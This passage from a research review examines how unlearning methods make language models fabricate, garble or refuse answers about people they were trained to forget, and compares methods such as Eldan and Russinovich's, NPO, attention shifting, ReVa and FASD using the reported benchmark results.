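One result counts against a simple link between more residue and more fabrication. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) sorts the answers of unlearned models into true recall, plausible but incorrect content, and hallucination, which it defines to include incoherent and off-topic text. It found that recall and hallucination moved in opposite directions as the forgotten material became more entangled with other knowledge. That makes sense if a model with plenty of residue tends to answer correctly, which is a problem for privacy but not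 necessarily for accuracy. Plausible but incorrect answers probably matter most for a person's reputation, and a count of hallucinations under this definition would leave them out.

Residue may cause false statements that full removal would have avoided, but this is still an inference, because a model with no knowledge of a person can also invent a father and give him an invented profession. To test it, researchers could compare the false answers of an unlearned model with those of the retrained reference, and measure what share of each contains true details about the person in the wrong place. If the share is much higher in the unlearned model, the residue is supplying details for its false answers.

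Relearning experiments could measure the order in which facts return, which none of these studies did. If many articles covered a criminal charge and only one covered the acquittal, later training might bring back the charge without the acquittal. A test that counts recovered facts would record this as one true detail.

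## What models say about people they were made to forget

After unlearning, models have replaced true details about people with admissions of ignorance, strings of random letters, and complete false biographies. Researchers have recorded many such replies, and the mix depends heavily on how the developers did the unlearning. Counting only the true details that return does not measure these replies.

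### The invented Harry Potter

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, described one of the first unlearning methods for language models. They wanted to make Llama 2 7B forget the Harry Potter books. They objected to running training in reverse because most of the words in a novel have nothing to do with its plot, so penalizing the model for completing "Hello. My name is" with "Harry" would make it worse at using the phrase "my name is". They also argued that if the model predicts "Ron" as the name of Harry's best friend, suppressing "Ron" only makes "Hermione" more likely.

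They asked instead what a model that had never read the books would write next, and trained on that:

1. GPT-4 read passages from the books and listed about 1,500 distinctive terms with ordinary replacements. "Harry" became "Jon", "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy" and "Quidditch" became "Skyball".
2. The researchers put the replacements into the text and recorded the score s that the original model gave each possible next word.
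3. They gave a copy of the model extra training on the books and recorded its scores, r, on the unaltered text. Any word that the copy favoured more strongly lost points: new score = s − 5 × max(0, r − s).
4. They trained the original model to predict the top-scoring words when it read the unaltered text.

After 120 rounds, the probability of "magic" following "Harry Potter studies" had fallen from 22% to zero, while the probability of "the" had risen from 9% to 57%.

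The last step explains the false biographies. Text about an ordinary man called Jon goes on to mention a job, friends and places he visits, and the model learns to continue text about Harry Potter in the same way. The procedure does not teach it that it lacks information. When the researchers asked who Harry Potter is, the model described him as "a British actor, writer, and director". It also wrote that his best friends were a talking cat and a dragon.

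Qu, Ding and colleagues (2024) put more questions to the released model in *The Frontier of Data Erasure*, a survey of unlearning. The model's answers added that Potter was best known for *The Inbetweeners* and *Cuckoo*, which are real television comedies. When asked whether J.K. Rowling had written the Harry Potter series, the model answered no and credited Michael Morpurgo, a real children's author. Another reply denied that the series existed and attributed Jo Nesbø's Harry Hole novels to her. The model attributed *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* to Chris Moriarty in one answer and to Mark P. Swift in another.

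Eldan and Russinovich wanted to remove the Harry Potter books from a model, not facts about J.K. Rowling, but the model no longer credited her with writing them. It also mixed leftover knowledge with invention. It correctly agreed that Ron and Hermione were students of Gryffindor, then described Gryffindor as a class at "Gryffindor's Academy". Qu and colleagues think that a model unable to summarise a book should say that the information is not accessible.

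These are selected examples, and the original Llama 2 also made mistakes, such as crediting wizard's chess, a game from the Harry Potter books, to the novelist Patrick Rothfuss. To find out how many errors unlearning adds, researchers need questions that the model could answer before unlearning.

### A test on 100 real people

In *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) chose 100 real people whose Wikipedia pages averaged fewer than 2,000 views a month, and had GPT-4 write questions from each page. They kept a question only if Llama 2 7B had answered it correctly, and a person only if at least four of their questions remained. That left 476 questions.

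Because of this selection, nearly every false answer after unlearning is new. The selection also makes the results overstate the effect on a typical little-known person, whom the model would often have been wrong about already.

The researchers made the model forget 2, 20 or all 100 people at once. It was supposed to remember everything else on their Wikipedia pages. For instance, after forgetting the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, it should still know that Rantzau, his birthplace, is in Holstein. Another 1,826 questions tested this kind of knowledge, and 493 covered popular people such as Elon Musk.

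Liu and colleagues measured fabrication by having GPT-4 read each reply, with the person's name hidden, and decide whether it gave an answer or indicated that the information was unavailable. The rejection rate is the share of replies that indicated the information was unavailable. They treat a high rate as a sign that the model avoids fabrication, since a reply that doesn't decline must either invent something or reveal the truth.

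They compared their own method, which uses 20 substitute names, with seven others. The table gives the rejection rate, GPT-4's rating of how fluent and relevant the replies were, and each model's answer to a question about the professions of Benedetto Varchi, an Italian humanist, historian and poet.

| Method | Rejection rate | Reply quality (0 to 1) | Varchi's professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 69% | 0.01 | A string of the letter V |
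| NPO | 32% | 0.16 | Began describing Pope Benedict XVI |
| Lowering the score of each original word ("deliberate imagination") | 60% | 0.57 | Artist and architect |
| Eldan and Russinovich, as rebuilt by Liu's team | 49% | 0.67 | Swiss-Italian mathematician, physicist and engineer |
| Improved version with one substitute name | 82% | 0.63 | Swiss-Italian physician, naturalist and philosopher |
| Instruction to act as if it never knew the person | 88% | 0.85 | Declined |
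| Training to imitate the instructed model | 85% | 0.72 | 17th-century physician and alchemist |
| 20 substitute names | 84% | 0.86 | Declined |

The rebuilt version of Eldan and Russinovich's method is the most worrying for someone in Varchi's position. The model it produced answered about half the questions, and its reply about him gave a false nationality, career and dates (1684 to 1743) that a reader would have no reason to doubt. But GPT-4 also judged that this method revealed more true information than any other, so not all the answers were invented.

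NPO declined even less often, but it rarely leaked true information. It scored 0.93 out of 1 for withholding such information. A partial leak loses half a point and a full leak loses one, so at most 14% of its replies leaked anything. At least 54% of the questions therefore got a reply that neither declined nor revealed anything true. But GPT-4 gave fluent, relevant made-up answers full marks for quality, and NPO's quality score was only 0.16, so most of those replies were probably garbled or about somebody else.

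The plain instruction did well on both measures, but it had serious drawbacks. The instructed model also refused to name the reality show that Donald Trump hosted. Its score for withholding the facts dropped from 83 out of 100 to 5 when the researchers placed up to 100 ordinary questions and answers about other people before the real question.

### Why 20 names work better than one

With one substitute name, the model learns to describe the forgotten person as it would describe one particular stranger. Liu and colleagues wanted a description that depended on nobody's biography. In principle, that means averaging over every set of facts that could have been true of the person:

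probability of the next word = sum over all possible sets of facts of (probability of the word given those facts × probability of those facts).

A model has learned only the facts of this world, so the researchers used other names to represent different lives the person could have had. They put each name into the Wikipedia page, told the model to complete a passage about the person with that name, and recorded its predictions. They then changed the name back in the predictions, averaged them across all 20 names, and trained the model to match the average.

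Averaging over many substitute names encourages the model to abstain. Suppose that for each name, the model gives one birthplace a probability of 60% and "unknown" 5%. With a single name, that birthplace is by far the most likely answer. But if each of 20 names has a different favoured birthplace, each birthplace averages only 3%, while "unknown" stays at 5% and becomes the most likely answer.

Liu and colleagues checked this by varying the number of names, with 30 runs at each setting. Replies such as "I don't know" became more common as the number rose, even before any training, when answers came directly from the averaged predictions. The trained model showed the same pattern, although its training text was Wikipedia pages with no refusals.

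The paper reports that the model indicated the information was unavailable for over 90% of the questions, but gives a rate of 84% in its detailed comparison. The main charts scale each score so that the best method gets 100, which may explain the difference. Either way, the model still answered some questions about people it was supposed to have forgotten.

Changing the name back was also important. When the researchers skipped that step and used famous substitutes, the model replied to a question about the actress Dany Robin's birth name by saying that Donald Trump's birth name is Donald John Trump.

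### The retrained reference prefers one name

Liu and colleagues tested the one-name and 20-name versions on TOFU, the test with 200 invented authors. Both did well at forgetting 20 of the authors, but the one-name version came closer to the retrained reference. A developer who wants a model to resemble that reference would apparently do better with one name, even though 20 names led to less fabrication.

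The reason is how the models spread their probabilities. Averaging makes the right answer and its false alternatives about equally likely. The reference, which was never trained on the authors, still gives some answers much higher probabilities than others, and so does the model trained with one name. The sound of a name or the wording of a question may make some answers much more likely even when a model has no information about the person.

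This gives some experimental support to Cai and colleagues, who defend false answers after unlearning by arguing that the reference may give them too. It also confirms that matching the reference can conflict with admitting missing knowledge. But the conflict may be mild in practice. In the detailed comparison on real people, the one-name version declined 82% of the questions and the 20-name version 84%. Averaging helped more when the model had to forget only two people. The other improvements, such as changing the name back, together produced a much larger gain, since the rebuilt original method declined only 49%.

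Nobody trained Llama 2 again without any of the pages that mention the 100 real people, so the unlearned model can't be compared with one that never saw those pages. The test can show that unlearning replaced right answers with false ones, but not whether removing all those pages would have done the same.

### How an invented answer passes as forgetting

Developers could easily miss all this. Tests that look only for leaked details accept inventions as forgetting, and so do several other common scores.

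Eldan and Russinovich measured how much their model revealed about the Harry Potter books. They gave it 300 prompts and counted only completions that contained details from the books or typical themes such as wizards. The score fell from 0.290 to 0.007 after unlearning. This measure doesn't penalize false statements, so a completion that calls Harry Potter a British actor gets the best possible score.

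ROUGE, a standard measure of overlapping words, has a similar problem. The version used in these tests is

ROUGE-L recall = longest run of shared words in the same order, allowing gaps ÷ number of words in the right answer.

For Varchi, the right answer is "Humanist, historian, poet". The false answer that he was a mathematician, physicist and engineer shares none of those words, so it scores zero, which counts as complete forgetting. "I don't know" also scores zero.

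With longer answers, ROUGE scores can mislead in the opposite direction. In TOFU, the right answer to one question is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." A model that replaced "Historical Fiction" with "Romance" would match eight of the ten words and score 80%, as if it had remembered most of the fact. A false answer can therefore count as forgetting or as remembering, depending on how many of the original words it keeps.

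TOFU's own score, forget quality, comes from its statistical test on truth ratios, the wrong-to-right probability ratios of the unlearned model and the reference. The test finds the largest gap between the two models:

D = largest difference, over all values t, between the shares of questions with a truth ratio of at most t.

Forget quality is the p-value of this test. A high value means the test can't distinguish the two sets of ratios. Suppose the reference model assigns wrong genres three times the probability of the right one for a certain author. An unlearned model that does the same, and matches the reference on the other questions, gets a top score, even though it may generate a confident answer with the wrong genre, such as romance.

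A model that produces random words can also score well on forget quality. Maini and colleagues warn that such a model may give right and wrong answers similarly tiny probabilities, so its truth ratios can resemble those of the reference. They therefore report forget quality together with a general usefulness score, which combines nine measurements so that one very low result pulls down the whole score. The usefulness score catches a broken model, but a model that writes fluent false biographies only about the forgotten people can pass both tests.

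The rejection rate is the only one of these measures designed to penalise made-up answers, and it too has weaknesses. GPT-4 had to label each reply "answer" or "information unavailable", with no category for nonsense, which is probably why gradient ascent got a rejection rate of 69% with a reply quality of almost zero. The instructions also told GPT-4 to count a reply as "unavailable" if it said that the person does not exist or is fictional, which is false and possibly harmful when the person is real.

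A fair test would separately count true answers, believable false answers, nonsense and admissions of ignorance. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* comes fairly close by sorting answers into three groups, but none of them is for admissions of ignorance.

### Errors about people who were not the target

Unlearning one person can also change what a model says about others. When Maini and colleagues made a model forget 10 of the invented authors, its answers about the remaining invented authors got much worse. Its answers about real authors deteriorated less, and its knowledge of general facts hardly changed. They say, without giving an error rate, that unlearning biographies can make a model answer biographical questions about Barack Obama incorrectly. They attribute this to training being designed to generalise, so what a model learns about one biography affects its answers about others.

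Some models also got neighbouring facts wrong in the test on real people. Varchi's family name is linked to the Tuscan town of Montevarchi, and one question was about which industries helped the town grow under the Medici. The right answer is agricultural trade, wool and silk. The one-name model answered wine. The model trained with "deliberate imagination" confused the town with Montepulciano, while the 20-name model correctly named wool and silk. The wine error is minor, but it is as believable as the false biographies.

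A newer test covers 200 public figures, including Stephen King, and somewhat newer models. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, compared methods that suppress facts, methods that teach a model to refuse and methods that teach it substitute facts. They define

retain cost = accuracy lost on other knowledge ÷ accuracy lost on the forgotten people.

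The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B.

| Training | Correct about forgotten people | Correct about other subjects | Retain cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 92.1% | – |
| Gradient ascent | 46.8% | 79.3% | 0.28 |
| NPO | 35.1% | 73.1% | 0.33 |
| Refusals | 51.7% | 74.1% | 0.44 |
| Refusals preferred to true answers | 45.2% | 68.9% | 0.54 |
| Substitute answers (AltPO) | 28.1% | 52.8% | 0.61 |
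| Substitute facts preferred to true ones | 36.8% | 41.0% | 0.92 |
| Substitute facts only | 62.4% | 53.2% | 1.30 |

In the last row, the model trained only on substitute facts was right more often about the people it should have forgotten than about everything else. Mistral 7B showed the same reversal: it was right 65.1% of the time about those people and 59.0% of the time about everything else.

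Lower accuracy can mean more refusals or more false answers. For the methods that teach refusal, Ye and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to models also refusing unrelated questions. For the methods that teach substitute facts, they found that models fabricated markedly more about subjects outside the target, which they call "hallucination spillover". They suggest that training a model to give false answers about some people teaches it to give false answers more generally. This is the most direct evidence so far that removing data about one person can lead a model to say false things about something else, although the method deliberately trains on falsehoods.

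Ye and colleagues also point out that developers often generate substitute facts one at a time without checking that they agree, so one passage may say that Stephen King was born in Beijing and another that he was born in Tokyo. They compared the directions in which pairs of passages pushed the model's weights. Nearly half of the pairs of false passages pushed in conflicting directions, compared with fewer than 10% of the pairs of true ones. Removing the contradictions reduced the damage to other knowledge, but took more work and computing. Ye and colleagues list Eldan and Russinovich's method among those prone to such contradictions, which might explain why its model named two different authors for the same book.

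Contradictory biographies did harm here, while mixing 20 of them helped Liu and colleagues, probably because of the order of the steps. Liu and colleagues averaged the predictions first, so every round of training pushed the model towards the same uncertain answer. Training on a collection of contradictory passages pushes the model firmly towards Beijing, then firmly towards Tokyo, and none of the passages contains a statement that the birthplace is unknown.

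All the models in these tests have 8 billion weights or fewer. Larger models can correctly answer more questions about obscure people, so data removal could eliminate more correct answers, but some are also more likely to decline to answer. The error rates above therefore may not apply to the largest current chatbots.

### Nonsense in place of answers

Unlearning can damage a model's answers on other subjects, sometimes producing gibberish instead of believable falsehoods. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for harmless questions that a model could answer before unlearning but not afterwards. The models were made to forget dangerous subjects such as weapons, drugs and hazardous biology, so the results are only indirect evidence about what happens when models are made to forget people.

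They took keywords from the forgotten material and had a language model write harmless questions about them. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant an incomplete or nonsensical reply. No answer scored 1 before unlearning, and the table shows the share that did afterwards. The last column gives the mean score of the remaining answers, calculated from the published averages.

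| Method | Answers scoring 1 | Mean score before unlearning | Mean score of the remaining answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, with a penalty for changing other answers | 75.2% | 7.3 | 6.1 |
| Gradient ascent, with random replies | 38.5% | 7.3 | 5.0 |
| NPO, with ordinary training on other text | 31.7% | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| RMU | 45.7% | 7.8 | 7.4 |

RMU either ruined an answer or left it almost as good as before. NPO ruined fewer answers but made the rest noticeably worse. Believable errors are more likely among these mediocre answers than among the ruined ones, although a quality score can't show how many such errors there were.

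Ko and colleagues then searched for failures more aggressively by training a separate model to write harmless questions and rewarding it when the unlearned model answered badly. The model unlearned with RMU gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers to 74 of the 75 questions this search produced (98.7%). An ordinary user would meet such failures far less often, because the researchers had kept only questions that had already made the model fail during the search. Still, standard tests would have missed the problem, since the same model's score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57.4%.

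The holes were hard to repair. Extra training on the failed questions restored most of the answers but also brought back some of the harmful content. Further searches then found new holes. When the researchers instead repeated the unlearning with the failed questions added to the retain set, each new model had about as many holes as the last.

In an August 2026 follow-up, *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models*, You, Chen and colleagues tested models that handle images as well as text. They reused the structure of forgotten replies, such as step-by-step instructions or phrases like "fill A with B", in requests about harmless topics such as cooking. After RMU, the average quality of LLaVA-1.5-7B's replies fell from 7.17 to 1.47 out of 10. The model refused only 2.9% of the requests, so most of the loss came from bad replies. After training to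 refuse, the average was 3.96, and the model refused 32.5% of the requests.

As with the Enron records, unlearning a text seems to affect what a model learned from texts with a similar form, as well as from texts on the same subject. Most short biographies cover birth, education, career and family in a similar way, so unlearning one could disturb answers about many other people. Maini and colleagues' remark about Obama fits this explanation, but neither study of knowledge holes tested biographies.

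You et al. also propose a repair that shields common sentence patterns from the unlearning. It restored LLaVA-1.5-7B's reply quality to 7.07, and the model complied with none of the harmful test requests. But with the same repair, the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B complied with 80% of the harmful requests, up from 17% before any unlearning. The researchers suspect that the method wrongly treated the model's refusals as a common sentence pattern and interfered with them.

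A believable error about a bystander is harder to find than nonsense, because testers would have to think of the right person and the right question in advance. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches more widely. It gives the original and altered models the same prompts, and a third model describes how their answers differ. A fourth model then checks whether that description distinguishes the two models on new answers. The system could reveal that an unlearned model now describes a whole group of people differently, but somebody would still have to check which of the new descriptions were false.

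## Teaching a model to admit that it no longer knows

One way to repair a model that makes up answers after unlearning is to train it to say "I don't know", but the simplest version of this works badly. The model may refuse questions about everybody, or refuse one wording of a question and answer another, with the facts still in its weights. Newer methods do better, but their developers have tested them mostly on invented people or on subjects other than people.

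### Why "I don't know" is hard to teach

A model that has lost every fact about a person still needs to learn to abstain from answering questions about them. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) examined a reference model for the TOFU benchmark that was retrained without data on 20 of its invented authors. GPT-4o classified the model's answers to 74% of the questions about them as direct but false. For example, Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is a civil engineer and her mother is unemployed, but the model described a makeup artist and a research scientist. Yuan and colleagues point out that other people may believe and repeat such answers, and that the person may then have to correct the errors by publishing the facts they wanted removed.

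Refusal training pairs each question about a forgotten author with a reply drawn at random from 100 variants of "I don't know", and makes that reply more likely. Ordinary training continues on questions about other authors. The table shows how much Llama 2 7B's answers overlapped with the correct ones after it was trained to forget ten authors.

| Training | Forgotten authors | Other invented authors | Real authors | World facts |
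|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Refusal training with answer preservation | 3% | 76% | 90% | 89% |

The model in the first row refused almost everything, including questions about world facts such as where the Eiffel Tower is. The refusals spread because questions about an author the model was trained to forget look much like questions about any other author. Ordinary training on the other authors keeps correct answers about them likely, but it doesn't make "I don't know" less likely.

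The change was shallow. When the researchers fed this model the right answers about other authors word by word, it still gave each next word an average probability of 74%. A refusal only has to be more likely than the answer at the start of the reply, and the model then never reaches the answer it could have completed.

Answer preservation, the remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose, adds a loss on questions the model should still answer:

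answer-preservation loss = (1/β) × log(1 + (probability of a refusal ÷ probability of the right answer)^β).

The loss grows when a refusal becomes more likely relative to the right answer, so training corrects the model most strongly where refusals are starting to spread. As the second row shows, this largely solved the problem on TOFU.

Training the model to say that it doesn't know did not remove the knowledge. The model refused nearly all the questions about the authors it was meant to forget, but it still gave the words of the true answers an average probability of about 71%. Another method from the same paper, which trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about the material it should forget, reduced that figure to below 2%. But that method doesn't teach the model to say that it doesn't know.

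*Unlearners Can Lie* tested refusal training with answer preservation on hazardous biology, using Llama 3 8B. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions barely changed, from 71.1% to 70.7%. It refused only 15% of open questions, and it abandoned about two thirds of those refusals when the testers asked whether it was sure. The training used multiple-choice questions that a language model had generated from biology texts, so refusals had to carry over to different questions in the test, whereas Yuan and colleagues had tested forgetting on the questions they trained on. *Unlearners Can Lie* concludes that this kind of training mostly links certain trigger phrases to the words "I don't know".

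When a refusal fails, a model whose knowledge is intact will probably tell the truth, which is a privacy failure but not a false statement. If an earlier step has damaged the knowledge, the model can do little except guess. A fragile refusal could therefore be worse for the person described when the facts have been partly removed than when they are intact.

### Turning attention away from the facts

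Like averaging over substitute names, Tan and colleagues' attention shifting method is meant to make a model abstain without training it on any written refusals. It changes how much the model draws on each earlier word as it writes.

1. In each text about a forgotten author, software marks 60% of the words as likely to carry facts, mainly names, other nouns and verbs.
2. The method calculates a new attention pattern. It multiplies the attention on every marked word by 1 − λ, then rescales the whole pattern so that it adds up to one.
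3. Small add-on modules learn to reproduce this pattern, while the model's original weights stay fixed.
4. On texts about other authors, the modules learn the opposite, paying slightly more attention to the important words.

The two goals share one objective:

total loss = α × distance from the weakened pattern on forgotten text + (1 − α) × distance from the strengthened pattern on other text.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writing about an author's father puts 40% of its attention on "father", 40% on "hairdresser" and 20% on words such as "the" and "a". With λ at 0.99, the first two drop to about 2% each and the other words rise to 96% in total. The model can still write grammatically, but it has almost none of the information it needs to state the fact.

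In the main test, the researchers removed information about five of TOFU's invented authors from Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 compared each answer with the original and judged whether it repeated the fact or contained plausible false information. When the researchers used attention shifting, GPT-4 found neither in any answer. When they reworded the questions or added noise to them, 5% to 7% of the answers contained fabrications. Accuracy on the remaining invented authors rose by six percentage points, and accuracy on real authors and world facts fell by three.

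A rival method, ULD, subtracts the predictions of a small helper model that has learned the material to be forgotten. The resulting answers stayed fluent but were often false. They gave Evelyn Desmet's birthplace as London instead of Brussels, and listed Jaime Vasquez's parents, a chef and a writer, as a businessman and a housewife.

The model with attention shifting answered both questions with "Nobody knows." Asked about Desmet's genre, it replied "blank", and asked about another author's themes, "nobody". These replies are safer than an invented birthplace, but they aren't really admissions of ignorance. Taken literally, "Nobody knows" is false, since somebody presumably knows where Desmet was born. In the same experiment, models unlearned with reversed training and NPO produced garbled output that also contained "nobody" and "nobody knows". The phrase may be what this model produces when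 unlearning disrupts it, rather than a sign that it has detected a gap in its knowledge.

The most useful result for understanding partial removal comes from a test in which Tan and colleagues varied the setting λ, the share of attention they took away from the marked words.

| Attention removed from marked words | Fall in overlap with the true answers | Answers with fabrications |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69% | 62% |
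| 40% | 73% | 59% |
| 60% | 87% | 61% |
| 80% | 90% | 48% |
| 99% | 99% | 0% |

The original model had learned to answer these questions exactly, so it presumably fabricated very little. Moderate suppression led to fabrications in about half to three fifths of the answers, and near-total suppression led to none. A developer who checked only the overlap at 80% would see that it had fallen by nine tenths and might well stop there, even though almost half of the answers contained fabrications. Marking fewer words also led to more fabrications, which appeared in 65% of answers when the method marked a fifth of the words and in 26% when it marked two fifths.

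Tan and colleagues suggest that moderate suppression spreads the model's attention across uninformative words, so it lacks a clear focus but can still construct an answer. This is some of the best evidence that removing part of what a model uses can be worse than removing nearly all of it. But the experiment weakened access to facts rather than deleting data. The zero in the last row is also due in large part to replies so short that they contain almost no claims.

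Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method suppresses behaviour and may leave traces of the facts inside the model, so relearning remains possible.

### Steering towards a state of not knowing

*Unlearners Can Lie* requires an unlearned model to admit that it lacks the forgotten knowledge rather than just stay silent. The model should also stick to that admission when someone asks again, and stay accurate and honest about everything else. The paper tested nine existing methods, and none met this standard. One used refusal training, three scrambled the model's internal representations, and five relied on reversed training or variants of NPO.

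Some apparent admissions of ignorance were due to the position of the answer option. The testers added "I don't know" as a fifth option, E, to multiple-choice questions, and a version of Llama 3 8B unlearned with NPO chose it 71% of the time. When they replaced the text of option E with an irrelevant remark about liking the weather in California, the model still chose E 71% of the time. In a similar test on another model, Zephyr 7B, the testers shuffled the options, and the NPO version chose "I don't know" about 19% of the time, close to the 20% expected from random choice.

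For open questions, the main measure is

stable refusal rate = share of questions refused at first × share of those refusals that survive a follow-up.

The follow-up asked the model whether it was really sure it didn't know, and told it to answer yes or no. A "yes" or another refusal counted as consistent.

The paper's own method, ReVa, builds on RMU, which pushes the representation of forgotten text towards a random direction. ReVa instead uses a direction that the model produces when it is about to admit ignorance.

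1. Take a model that has already forgotten the material through RMU.
2. Ask it 20 questions that it can't answer, such as how many neurons a particular John Smith has in his brain, with firm instructions to admit uncertainty.
3. Record the model's representation just before each reply begins, and average the 20 recordings to get a refusal direction.
4. Train the model so that forgotten text produces a representation close to that direction, while a heavily weighted retain loss protects other text.

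The forget loss in the last step is

‖representation of the forgotten text − c × refusal direction‖²,

where c sets the target's length. On two graphics processors, this training took about six minutes, compared with three and a half hours for refusal training with answer preservation.

The table shows results for Zephyr 7B. BLUR is a version of RMU designed to do less damage to other knowledge.

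| Method | Refused at first | Refused and held to it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| BLUR | 8.8% | 6.6% |
| Maximum uncertainty | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

RMU alone removed the knowledge well but almost never led the model to admit the loss. Refusal training on top of RMU produced slightly more first refusals than ReVa did, but well over half of those refusals failed at the follow-up. After RMU, ReVa's stable rate was 1.7 times that of refusal training, which the paper describes as nearly double. After BLUR, it was 2.4 times as high.

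The follow-up test is fairly easy, and its scoring gives higher scores to a model that tends to say "yes". In a longer test that used natural rewordings over five rounds, a ReVa model refused 64% of questions in the first round, 52% in the second and 25% in the fifth. ReVa also helped little on multiple-choice questions, where the model picked "I don't know" at most about 9% of the time.

ReVa depends on the model having already forgotten the material. When the researchers skipped RMU, the model refused less than 3% of questions and kept its original multiple-choice accuracy of about 65%. With both RMU and ReVa, accuracy fell to 31%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and the model's general knowledge barely declined.

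It is uncertain whether this would work for a person, because the forgotten material was hazardous biology. The refusal direction doesn't depend on biology, and the question about John Smith suggests that it could represent ignorance about people too. But the method requires applying RMU first, and RMU seriously damaged other knowledge in the Enron test. A refusal aimed at one person could also spread to others because biographies resemble one another, and the ReVa tests did not check for that.

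They also didn't count how many of the answers that weren't refusals contained false statements. After RMU and ReVa, the model failed to refuse about 39% of open questions, although it had lost most of the relevant knowledge. In one example from RMU alone, the model made up a description of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of heart risks. If a model failed to refuse a similar share of questions about a person, that person would want to know how many of the answers were made up.

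### Separate signals for forgetting and refusing

*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* comes closer to the case of a person. Its method, Forget-Aware Self-Distillation (FASD), aims to make the model lose the target fact, refuse only questions about what it has lost, and keep its other knowledge. To check that the fact is lost, the testers make the model choose an answer with no option to refuse. The model should not consistently rank the true answer first or last, because anyone who noticed that it always came last could recover it by picking the least likely option.

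FASD trains one copy of the model and uses a frozen copy of the original as a teacher. It gives three training signals equal weight:

- **Forgetting.** An NPO loss applies only to the words that carry the fact. In "The person's name is Jasper Norwood", it suppresses "Jasper Norwood" and leaves the rest of the sentence alone.
- **Refusing.** The trained copy writes its own answers about a forgotten person. The frozen copy, under an instruction that it has no information about this person, supplies probabilities for each next word, and the trained copy learns to match them.
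- **Retaining.** For questions about other people, the frozen copy receives the right answer in advance, and the trained copy again learns to match its probabilities.

The second signal can reinforce the fact being removed, because the frozen copy that acts as the teacher still contains it. If the trained copy has already written "Jasper", the teacher is likely to suggest "Norwood" despite its instruction. FASD therefore deletes the target words from the teacher's suggestions before the trained copy learns from them.

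The test data, MLLMU-Bench, contains profiles of 500 invented people, each with a face picture, a biography and a set of questions. Three models that handle both images and text learned these profiles and then had to forget 5% of them. The benchmark also includes reworded questions with altered pictures of the forgotten people. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy on the original and reworded questions. Random guessing would score 25%.

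| Model | Original questions, before → after | Altered questions, before → after | Refusal quality after (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 49.2% → 1.7% | 49.2% → 7.5% | 5.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.7% → 5.0% | 60.8% → 40.0% | 4.42 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.7% → 19.2% | 41.7% → 35.8% | 5.00 |

GPT-4o-mini scored refusal quality on open questions. A fitting refusal got 5, an unsupported guess got 1 or 2, and the true answer got 0. The five older methods that the researchers ran themselves scored between 0.06 and 1.10, which means many of their answers must still have been correct. FASD scored much higher.

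In the ordinary multiple-choice test, a model could refuse to answer, and a refusal counted as not choosing the right answer. The smallest model's accuracy of 1.67%, though far below the 25% expected from guessing, therefore can't show whether it broke the paper's rule against ranking the true answer last. As a comparison, the researchers instructed the original 8-billion-weight model to reply only "I don't know". It scored 0% on the ordinary test but 43% when it had to choose.

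The researchers ran the forced-choice test only on the 8-billion-weight model. After FASD, it ranked the true answer first for 19 of 120 questions, second for 36, third for 36 and last for 29. The true answer came first a little less often than the 30 times expected by chance, but always picking the last-ranked option would have been right only 24% of the time. When the researchers reordered the options to cancel any preference for a particular letter, accuracy was 28%. The 8-billion-weight model therefore meets the condition reasonably well, but nobody has checked whether the 4-billion-weight model, with its 1.67%, also does.

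More seriously, the 8-billion-weight model still chose the right answer for 40% of the altered questions, and its open answers overlapped with the true ones almost as much as before unlearning. The altered pictures are the more likely cause, because rewording alone left accuracy at about 4% in a separate check with three new wordings of each question. Someone who uploads a different photograph of a forgotten person might get an answer instead of a refusal. The refusal scores come only from the original questions, so they don't show whether such answers are true or false.

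The forgetting and refusing signals are also less separate than the paper's title suggests. Forced-choice accuracy in the 8-billion-weight model was 64% before unlearning, 50% without the forgetting signal, 58% without the refusing signal and 16% with both. Suppressing the words of the answer therefore had only a small effect by itself. Learning to refuse may move the model away from its old answers and make the suppression last, but the experiment doesn't establish why the combination works.

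### The costs of abstention

Teaching a model to abstain about one person can make it refuse questions about others. With the full version of FASD, the 8-billion-weight model refused 1.2% of questions about people it should remember. Without the retaining signal, it refused all of them. The outcome evidently depends on good examples of what to keep, but a developer can't list everyone the model should still be able to describe.

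The damage was greater in a test on real people. Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to forget 20 people it had learned a lot about, then tested it with questions about 20 others. After plain refusal training, a combined score for its answers about the others fell from 0.61 to zero. Answer preservation kept the score at 0.53, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions, still fell from 51% to 34%. Yuan and colleagues suspect that this happened because the short trivia questions are too similar to the questions about the forgotten people.

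Removal requests also keep arriving. When Yuan and colleagues removed a tenth of the TOFU authors at a time, answer preservation protected the model's knowledge of the remaining authors, but its general knowledge deteriorated badly in the last few rounds. Adding unrelated examples to the retain set largely prevented this. Tan and colleagues warn that retained examples can partly undo earlier removals if they resemble the removed data too closely.

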